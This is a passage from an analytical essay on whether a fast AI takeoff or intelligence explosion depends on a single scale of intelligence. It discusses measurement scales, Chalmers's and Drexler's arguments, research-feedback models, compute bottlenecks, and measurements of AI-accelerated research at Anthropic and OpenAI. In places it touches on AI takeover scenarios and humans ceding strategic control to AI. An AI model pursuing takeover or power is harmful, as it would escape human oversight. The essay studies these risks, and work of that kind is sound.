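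Ten models are far too few to show that a correlation is zero, and the models may have misperceived the patterns rather than failed to reason about them. But in either case, a model's general score would mislead a user who needs the model to work from pictures. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether their factor measures intelligence or "achievement", meaning knowledge and skills already learned, because an intelligence test should contain unfamiliar problems and language models may have seen many similar ones during training.

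In the study by Hardy and colleagues, models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to following instructions, and tended to do worse on one specific to an informal kind of reasoning. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that developers can train a model in ways that raise one ability and lower another. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, the ranking agreed well with the leaderboard overall, but much less near the top. Only one of the models in the top 1% of the leaderboard was also in the top 1% by the general factor.

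A general factor also can't show that machines' abilities will keep rising, because the correlations would be the same if every model's score doubled. The Epoch index does track levels, but its units are partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. So whether the index rises in a straight line or bends upwards over time is weak evidence of whether ability is growing steadily or explosively.

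The index has no maximum value because of how the scale is built, so this isn't evidence that models can improve without limit. Chess ratings have no maximum either, even though no player can do better than perfect play.

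## Whether a fast takeoff requires a single scale of intelligence

Chess ratings and the Epoch index both express ability as numbers, but some numbers support stronger claims than others. Many show only that one system is better than another, which is not enough to support the claim that "intelligence is growing exponentially." Even if there is no such thing as general intelligence, that doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because people can state the fast-takeoff claim without mentioning general intelligence. Critics sometimes treat problems like these as reasons to expect no fast takeoff. Chollet's 2017 case against an intelligence explosion, for instance, relied partly on the claim that general intelligence does not exist.

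### What a ranking supports

The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens divided scales into four kinds, according to how much one can change the numbers without losing information. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) points out, for example, that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways to record length.

| Kind of scale | Example | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | These two are different |
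| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | This one is higher |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | This gap is twice that gap |
| Ratio | Length | This one is twice as long |

A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. But 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it makes little sense to call the warmer day "twice as hot". If numbers only rank things, any others in the same order would work as well.

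Suppose a company releases one AI model a year for four years, and everyone agrees that each is more intelligent than the last. The scores 1, 2, 3, 4 fit that ranking and rise in a straight line. The scores 1, 2, 4, 8 fit it equally well but rise exponentially, and the scores 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 also fit it but level off. The ranking alone therefore does not determine whether progress is linear, exponential or slowing.

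Exponential growth in intelligence therefore requires more than the ordering Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask for. Growth by a fixed percentage a year requires a ratio scale, and even the weaker claim that yearly gains are getting bigger requires an interval scale.

A few claims about growth in ability remain true when the scale changes. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if a measure of ability passes every finite level by a certain date, its logarithm does so by the same date. Hardly anyone expects ability to grow this way, however. Faster-than-exponential growth depends more on the choice of scale, because taking logarithms can turn it into ordinary exponential growth.

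An AI system's score can become infinite without its abilities becoming unlimited. Suppose a system makes one mistake per 100 tasks, and a later version makes one per 10,000. The number of tasks per mistake rises a hundredfold, while reliability rises from 99% to 99.99%. If the mistakes stop altogether, the number of tasks per mistake becomes infinite, but reliability only reaches 100%. Ord thinks the "time horizon" published by the evaluator METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, is somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test. The system could still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

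### Stating the claim without intelligence

The speed of a takeoff can be measured in time, which has a ratio scale whether or not intelligence does. For example, one could predict that AI will outperform the world's best research groups at every task on a published list within two years of first doing all the work of an AI laboratory's staff. One could test this by recording the dates and the results on each task, without a single scale of intelligence. Davidson's and Cotra's definitions of takeoff, which use automated tasks and years of technological progress, are similar.

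Costs are also easy to compare. If the cheapest way to reach a given test score cost $1 million last year and costs $100,000 now, the price has fallen tenfold, whatever the currency. The models Ord calls "labour explosion" models use this kind of quantity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise states its conditions for an explosion in terms of computing power and research labour. One condition is that labour can readily substitute for computing power.

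Research speed may be the clearest case. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) quotes a version of the argument that Yudkowsky published in 1996. In this version, computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AI does that work, each doubling also makes the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. The argument requires machines that can do a chip designer's job, without specifying how intelligent they are. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time to produce each new generation can keep shrinking towards zero. These doubts concern the growth rate and would be just as serious if intelligence had a perfect scale.

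Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, but the distinction may matter little in practice. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and would put it at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

These restatements cover less than the original claims. A falling cost shows that AI can do a known job more cheaply, not that it can do a job it could not do before at any price. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current kinds of AI good at everything, especially in fields where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

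### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers's main argument starts from intelligence and uses three levels of AI. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
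4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion could be true even if the takeoff were slow. Chalmers also considers "within years" a reasonable reading of "soon after", and argues that the later steps should be quick because AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

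The step from AI to AI+ depends on finding an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar problem, because making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning method and train for longer.

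The step from AI+ to AI++ is a more exact version of Good's argument. The first AI+ is ahead of its makers by some amount, and each machine builds a successor that is ahead of it by at least the same amount. This rules out a series of ever-smaller gains that never add up to much, but it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

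Chalmers adds in brackets that the thesis might apply only to "increases of a certain sort", but Thorstad leaves this out when quoting the thesis. The qualification is important because the argument only needs the thesis to hold for one type of machine, one size of improvement, and perhaps the first hundred generations, not "always".

Chalmers also concedes that the argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. Suppose the first machine scores 100 and each successor scores 10% more than its maker. After 49 generations, the score is above 10,000. If we use the base-10 logarithms of the scores instead, the same machines go from 2 to just over 4, and the gain per generation falls from about 2% to about 1%. The original scores fit the proportionality thesis, but their logarithms show diminishing returns.

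Chalmers therefore allows only measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence reasonably well. People who hold the many-abilities view will doubt that those intuitions pick out a single measure. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devised would be too human-centred, and Chalmers replied that it would at least capture something people care about. That seems right, but it shows only that the conclusion is important, and gives no reason to think that machines will improve proportionately on that measure.

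### A capacity that amplifies itself

In a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", Chalmers sets out a version that avoids much of this trouble. It makes three assumptions:

1. There is a capacity, G, such that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at building systems that have it.
2. People can build systems with more of G than people have.
3. There is another capacity, H, that people care about and that a large enough increase in G will raise.

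Chalmers suggests that G, which is not the psychologists' *g*, could be programming ability, and that H could be some particular kind of reasoning. If people build a machine that is 10% better at programming than they are, it can build one that is at least 10% better than itself, and 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase in G. H can grow more slowly than G. If raising H a hundredfold takes a thousandfold increase in G, the process needs 73 generations.

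This version doesn't require weighing programming against vision or verbal puzzles. It still needs a scale, because "proportionately" compares percentages, and taking the logarithm of a programming score changes those percentages, just as it would for an intelligence score. Programming also involves many skills, from finding bugs to deciding what is worth building. But these problems are smaller than the original one, because time and cost are natural units for a well-defined job and there are fewer skills to weigh.

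It is harder to show that any capacity amplifies itself for long. Chalmers points out that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But, as Thorstad objects, this is one favourable case from the earliest days of computing.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher" is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have taught teachers for centuries without causing one. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to produce the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better need not have pupils who teach 10% better, especially as the pupils approach the limits of their brains.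 AI designers may escape that limit because they can change the "brain" itself. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish an explosion. Chalmers writes that the case for one "may turn largely" on the proportionality thesis and the range of possible minds, and regrets that none of the commentators concentrated on them.

### Whether other abilities would follow

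An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if no other ability rose with it. Chalmers lists abilities that people care about, including doing science, making weapons, taking over the world, bringing about peace and being happy. Improving most of these does not lead to further improvement, so they will explode only if they are linked to an ability that does. Correlations between test scores are weak evidence of such a link, for the reasons given in the previous section.

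Chalmers has a strong reply, which is that a system with G need not have H itself, as long as it can build systems that do. An AI that was excellent at AI research but hopeless at chemistry might design another AI that was an excellent chemist. AI research differs in this way from most skills, such as chess, where getting better does little to create other abilities.

To train the chemist, however, the AI researcher would need data and some way to tell good chemistry from bad. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Politics is probably harder than chemistry in this respect. A government may wait years to learn whether a policy worked, and a negotiator's success depends on whether particular people trust them.

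Some abilities also have ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner could lose a game that was unfairly set up, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system far ahead. This weakens Chalmers's formal definition, which requires that enough G will produce any level of H. But an ability with a ceiling could still rise far above the human level, so ceilings weaken the definition more than they reduce concern about the outcome of a takeoff.

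Chalmers thinks an explosion is most likely to fail because people or machines choose not to build the next system. In principle, a system with far less overall intelligence than a person could start an explosion, provided it could improve itself. This is more plausible on the many-abilities view, under which we would expect machines to have very uneven abilities.

### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) also drops the assumption of a single self-improving machine. AI research consists of many tasks, such as inventing training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. In Drexler's model, a separate AI service could perform each task, while other services test the results and coordinate the work.

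Drexler calls the whole collection "comprehensive AI services". The collection is general because it includes the service of developing new services. If a customer needs a translator for a rare language, the development services build one. The translator doesn't need the ability to build AI or any goal beyond finishing the translation.

In this model, the collection improves as a whole, and no program has to rewrite itself. A better search service might find a network design that improves the chip-design service, and the resulting chips would let the search service try more designs. Drexler argues that if AI can automate any human task, it can automate AI research, since people currently do that research. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on AI being able to automate any task, and Drexler expected fundamental new ideas to require human insight for some time.

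The model allows for fast progress. Drexler writes that as more tasks are automated, AI development could reach a pace that "has no obvious limits", though people could readily control it. He thinks people have become complacent because they believe an intelligence explosion cannot happen until there is a self-improving agent, and he cites Chollet's 2017 essay in a footnote to this point.

AI companies have since relied more on general-purpose models than Drexler's picture would suggest. The same model may write code, read papers and analyse experiments. But Drexler's picture only has to be possible to show that the lack of a single scale doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. A collection of specialist systems could speed up AI research enormously even if nobody could rank them against one another.

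It also changes the question of who would hold power. Drexler is more concerned with "what humans might choose to do with their capabilities" than with the usual story, in which one machine becomes far more capable than everyone else and takes control. Companies and governments could use AI services to pursue power. His model allows for one organisation owning most of the research services, or for many competing.

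Drexler expects people to give AI control of fast tactical decisions in markets and battles but to keep control of strategy, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they get. This assumption seems less safe in a fast takeoff. If a rival's position could change completely in a month, strategy would become urgent too, and leaders might approve advice they had no time to understand.

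Some recent writers hold the many-abilities view and also expect an intelligence explosion. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call intelligence "high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity". They expect the next explosion to come from large societies of people and AI agents, in which an agent can copy itself, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 already produce something like a debate between points of view as they work, and that encouraging this makes the models more accurate on hard problems.

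However, Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" loosely. Their earlier examples include human language and writing, whose effects built up over thousands of years, and they give no timetable for the next one. Their position shows that the two beliefs are compatible, but it does little to help estimate speed. Genewein and colleagues, who believe in a continuum of intelligence, list large groups of AI systems as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, so the idea does not appeal only to critics of the single scale.

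### The weakest necessary skill

The many-abilities view still affects forecasts. If abilities can improve at different rates, no single curve can predict them all. A graph of falling research costs might predict next year's software well but be a poor guide to when AI will run a factory or negotiate a treaty. Anyone who extends the graph to those abilities needs a separate reason to think they will follow the same trend.

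Uneven abilities can also slow the takeoff, because a job that requires many skills may go only as well as the weakest skill allows. Thorstad mentions an analogy with the "O-ring" model in economics, in which the parts of a production process multiply together instead of adding up. Suppose a research project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. An AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them and 50% of the time at the other. Its average success rate per step is 94%, but it completes the whole project only 46% of the time. Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise this to 50%, while bringing the weak step up to 99% would raise it to 90%.

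An AI could therefore look superhuman on average and still be a mediocre researcher. It could also keep improving at what it already does well without speeding up research much.

A defender of fast takeoff can reply that a weak skill matters only until someone improves or bypasses it. Developers have a strong incentive to improve whichever skill limits the others, and AI researchers could help them. Repeating the weak step can also help. Five independent attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time, and if a program can recognise that success, the whole project will succeed about 88% of the time. People can also do the step themselves or find a method that doesn't need it.

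This reply works best where success is easy to recognise. Code that passes a good set of tests is probably usable, so an AI can practise, fail and try again with little loss. Nobody has a similar test for whether a research question is worth a year of computing time. Training and repeated attempts help less with such judgements. If a person makes them instead, the AI has to wait for that person.

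The word "until" can also cover a long time. Ten years is brief by historical standards, but a weakness that took that long to fix would prevent a fast takeoff if AI research required the missing skill. Once developers had fixed it, some other skill would become the weakest. Being bad at politics, by contrast, might not slow AI research at all, since testing a new training method doesn't require political skill.

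## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks in AI research

An AI with every skill that AI research requires might still speed it up only a little if each discovery takes far more work than the last, or if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. People can debate both possibilities in terms of months, researchers and computer chips without first settling whether intelligence has a single scale.

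### How long each doubling takes

In a simple model, the speed of the feedback depends on r, the number of times software ability doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Software ability is how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of computers, which is roughly what Ord's "labour explosion" models track. Cumulative research effort is all the research done on the software so far. If r is 2, doubling that effort makes the software four times as good. In this model AI does all the research, so doubling software ability also doubles the amount of research done each month.

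1. To double software ability, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. AI does that work twice as fast as it did the work for the previous doubling.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
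|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | About 1,000 years |

This is close to Bostrom's rate equation, but it uses a quantity that has units. Research gets harder in every row. Even when r is 2, each doubling takes 41% more work than the last, and progress accelerates only because the workforce doubles in the meantime. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore rules out an explosion only if it shows that they are getting harder quickly enough to put r below 1.

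The length of the first doubling also matters. If it took three months and r were exactly 1, ten doublings would take two and a half years. If ten doublings were enough to go from human level to far beyond it, the takeoff would be fast even without acceleration.

In 2025, researchers at Forethought estimated r at about 1.2 but thought it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling took 12 months, ten doublings would take about two and a half years with r at 3.6 and about 18,000 years with r at 0.4. The researchers thought a software explosion was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten.

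The model leaves out human researchers and any tasks that AI can't do. It assumes that experiments need no computing power and that companies never buy more of it. It also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work, although real teams often duplicate each other's efforts. Finally, it assumes that software can keep improving forever and that r never changes.

### Work that AI cannot do yet

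Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days of the work while a person has to do the other 10. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days. Speeding up 90% of a sequential process can therefore make the whole process at most ten times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that even infinitely fast coding can speed up a researcher's work only by a limited amount if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. If the rest used to take half of the researcher's time, the work can go at most twice as fast.

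A tenfold limit would still allow ten years of progress in one, enough for a fast takeoff. The limit also rises if AI learns to do more of the remaining work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a model in which better technology both makes AI cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If each doubling of the technology halved that share, it would fall from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and the limit in the example would rise from 10 to 20 to 40. If each doubling removed only a tenth of the share, the limit would rise from 10 to about 11 and then 12. So if the share of tasks that only people can do hardly changed, an AI company could get steadily cheaper AI researchers and gain very little.

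OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) contains evidence that some bottlenecks are disappearing while others persist. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell as coding agents got better at fixing such problems, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

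### Computing power and experiments

The need for computing power is harder to automate away, because AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Since 2025, the dispute has been about how far more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Here, it is the percentage by which a company raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If σ is 0, more researchers are useless without more computing power, and vice versa.

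The next table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same computing power. It uses the standard formula for combining two inputs and assumes both start out equally important.

| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No faster | No faster | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8 times | 16 times |
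| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | None |

The last three rows are fairly similar when labour rises tenfold and diverge only when it rises much more. So a company could get a substantial speedup from its first AI researchers and still learn little about whether a lack of computing power would eventually stop the speedup.

The value of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing power and labor substitute for each other easily. If so, a software-only explosion would be possible as long as r was above 1.

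Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. The newest models kept getting bigger, so a nearly full-size experiment got more expensive even though chips got cheaper. Measured this way, the same data gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. If the true value is 0, a million extra researchers with no extra experiments would achieve nothing. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became so much easier to find as software improved that even a fixed staff of human researchers could cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

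The data can't show which model is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's computing power for research was always a third of what it used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this could badly distort the second estimate especially, because it implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Epoch AI has since estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models, which is hard to reconcile with that ratio.

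People who doubt the bottleneck say that better researchers would need fewer experiments because they could choose more promising ideas and test them on small models first. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size reliably predicted the results at full size, a company could run a thousand tests for the price of one. This would make research faster from the start, but research would accelerate only if AI kept getting better at learning from small tests. People who believe in the bottleneck reply that an idea eventually has to work at full size, and that only a large experiment can show whether it does.

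Other writers take a middle position, in which σ is 1 and there is no upper limit. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which models technology in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking 70% of the weight in research because about 70% of American spending on research and development goes on labour. Ten times as much thinking would then speed up research about fivefold. But the 70% share comes from spending when researchers are human and scarce, so it may be a poor guide to a world with millions of cheap AI researchers and the same number of laboratories.

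Computing power appears to be scarce at OpenAI. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. According to OpenAI, the number of processors used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by training other models. They evidently had more work than their processors could handle, but this doesn't show how much faster they would have made progress with twice as many processors.

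### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Much of Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* in effect argues that r is low or will become low, though the paper does not use the model above. Thorstad argues that the claim that growth will stay fast for a long time is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, because growth usually slows as people use up the easy improvements.

The best-known evidence comes from the chip industry. Economists including Nicholas Bloom and Charles Jones found that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort behind this rose eighteenfold. Thorstad takes this as a sign that good ideas quickly become harder to find.

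In the feedback model, the same numbers give an r of about 5, because density doubled about 21 times while effort doubled just over four times. If chips had done their own research, with output in proportion to their density, each doubling would have taken less than 60% as long as the last. People did the research, however, and doubling the density of a chip does not double the number of engineers, so progress didn't explode. The true value of r may be lower, since chipmakers also benefited from work in fields such as optics that the count of researchers probably leaves out. But it would have to be much lower for these numbers to be evidence against an explosion.

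Findings about chips may not apply to AI software, where the evidence is thinner. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI examined the returns to research in several areas of computing. According to Whitfill and Wu's summary, Erdil's team found that the returns may be high enough for an intelligence explosion, but the evidence was imperfect and varied across areas.

Thorstad also points to tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting, in which exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance. For chess, this is partly an effect of the logarithmic Elo scale. Weather is a stronger example, because someone planning a harvest wants accurate forecasts for more days ahead, and each extra day takes far more computing than the one before. If the most important uses of AI are like this, software ability could grow explosively by the model's measure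 while the results people care about improve slowly.

A high r in the past doesn't guarantee a high r in the future either. An explosion needs r to stay above 1 through many doublings, and estimates of past r come from a young field in which people may have made the easiest discoveries first. This seems to be Thorstad's best point, but it doesn't show when the easy discoveries will run out, and there might be ten doublings before they do.

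### Growth in the economy and in hardware

In essays from about 2022 to 2024, Vinding argued that growth had slowed even as computers improved. The world economy grew by around 5% a year in the 1960s but by closer to 3% in recent decades, even though many more people worked in research. Growth in hardware had also slowed: the fastest supercomputers were improving less each year than they had before the early 2010s.

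The economic evidence has changed little, since the world economy still grew by about 3% in 2025. The hardware evidence needs more qualification. Individual chips improve more slowly than they once did, but companies have bought so many that the computing power available for AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate. This growth comes more from money and factories than from smarter machines, as Vinding's second model would suggest, and it could slow if investors lost interest.

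Falling economic growth is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the model's feedback loop was mostly missing from the twentieth-century economy. Growing richer did not lead countries to have more children who could become researchers. World population growth fell from about 2% a year in the 1960s to less than 1% now, which by itself accounts for a good part of the slowdown. If AI can do research, the number of researchers will no longer depend on birth rates. Past growth is then a poor guide to future growth, although Vinding would reply that energy, materials and factories could still limit it.

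### A ceiling that exists and a ceiling that is near

Thorstad's remaining argument concerns physical limits. Transistors can't shrink much below the size of a few atoms, and computers need energy and give off heat. These limits are undisputed, but they matter for takeoff only if machines would reach them before far surpassing human ability, and their existence alone doesn't show that machines would.

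Suppose r is 2 and software can improve only 32-fold before it hits a ceiling. If the first doubling took 12 months, all five would take just under three years, and then software progress would stop. Progress would follow an S-shaped curve rather than an explosion, but the difference might not matter to people living through it. If the ceiling were only a twofold gain away, there would be no significant explosion. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a data centre, which suggests that efficiency could improve considerably, though not that anyone knows how to achieve this.

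Progress that slowed while effort and computing power kept rising would be evidence of a nearby ceiling. One measure of progress is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. Loss has a floor above zero, since no one could predict every word a stranger will write. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's loss over time alongside OpenAI's. Both were still falling, which is some evidence against a ceiling so far. But loss falls partly because companies use more computing power, so these curves alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better ideas.

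### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw a lot of internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

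That estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

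METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Readers have to take this largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

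This counts against the view that bottlenecks would prevent AI from noticeably speeding up AI research. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts AI progress and takes the risk of a fast takeoff seriously, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The evidence weighs more against Vinding's prediction that growth will stay roughly on trend than against Thorstad's argument, which concerns a much longer run of improvements.

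The same result also suggests that the bottlenecks are real. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working to double overall progress:

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
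2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If each has half the weight and only the work sped up, the researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of two to three.
3. Ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, so after several months the necessary figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits. If these figures are roughly right, much of the extra work does not produce extra progress. Cotra still thinks a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. But the tenfold figure is an estimate rather than an observation, and it depends on giving experiments half the weight. Economists have not been able to confirm this sort of assumption.

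Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If that work took no time and the rest went at the old speed, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to about 1.35 times. Doubling the overall speed would therefore require AI to help people considerably with the other 74%.

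### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks from staff without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what the agents are good at.

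Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. The second result matters to the feedback model because inference code helps determine how many AI researchers a company can run on its computers. An agent that was good at monitoring training runs but bad at inference code would save people time but add little to the AI workforce.

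Supporters of a fast takeoff can point out that success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, while critics can point out that agents still failed at most of the tasks people chose to give them and that researchers in OpenAI's interviews complained about the agents' judgement. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this means three people with agents do as much as five without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. That is far below the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's employees report, though the questions and companies differ.

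### Why neither measurement gives r

Calculating r requires knowing how many times software ability doubled on a fixed stock of computers, and how many times cumulative research effort doubled over the same period. METR measured how quickly scores on an index rose, but a point on that index is not a fixed fraction of a doubling in software ability, and Anthropic's computing power was growing at the same time. OpenAI measured how often agents finish tasks, not what their work achieved.

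Suppose a company's software ability doubles one year and quadruples the next. If cumulative research effort doubled in the second year, r is 2, and each doubling of ability will take less time than the last once AI does all the work. If effort quadrupled, r is 1, and the doublings will keep taking the same time. If it rose sixteenfold, r is 0.5, and each doubling will take longer than the last. An outsider who saw only the faster progress could not tell which case applied.

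Automation can also produce an initial burst of progress when r is low. Suppose r is 0.5 and the next doubling would have taken 12 months with human researchers. AI then takes over the research and works ten times as fast. The next five doublings take 1.2, 2.4, 4.8, 9.6 and 19.2 months. Software improves 16-fold in a year and a half, and then progress is slower than before AI took over. A twofold speedup at Anthropic could be the start of either a burst like this or an explosion.

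Better data would help distinguish them. A company could record how much computing power its newest methods need to match an older model, along with the cumulative effort of its people and AI systems. It could then see whether that effort grows twofold, fourfold or sixteenfold for each fourfold gain in software ability. Anthropic may already have some of these figures. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw estimates of the company's algorithmic progress but could not describe them publicly.

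## How far culture explains human ability, and whether AI inherits it

OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of automated research cover only a few months, so people who argue about takeoff also appeal to the much longer record of human history. Human brains have not grown in the last 20,000 years, so progress since then must have come mostly from culture, the knowledge and practices that people learn from one another. But this doesn't explain why humans began to accumulate culture and other apes did not. If the main reason was a better brain, an even better artificial mind might leave people as far behind as people left chimpanzees. If the main reason was that people learn so much from one another, how far AI gets ahead depends a lot on how well it can learn from people too.

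### Children and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from starting school. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from each other, the children should have led mainly on the social tasks.

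Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as copying someone's solution to a puzzle or working out what a person was trying to do.

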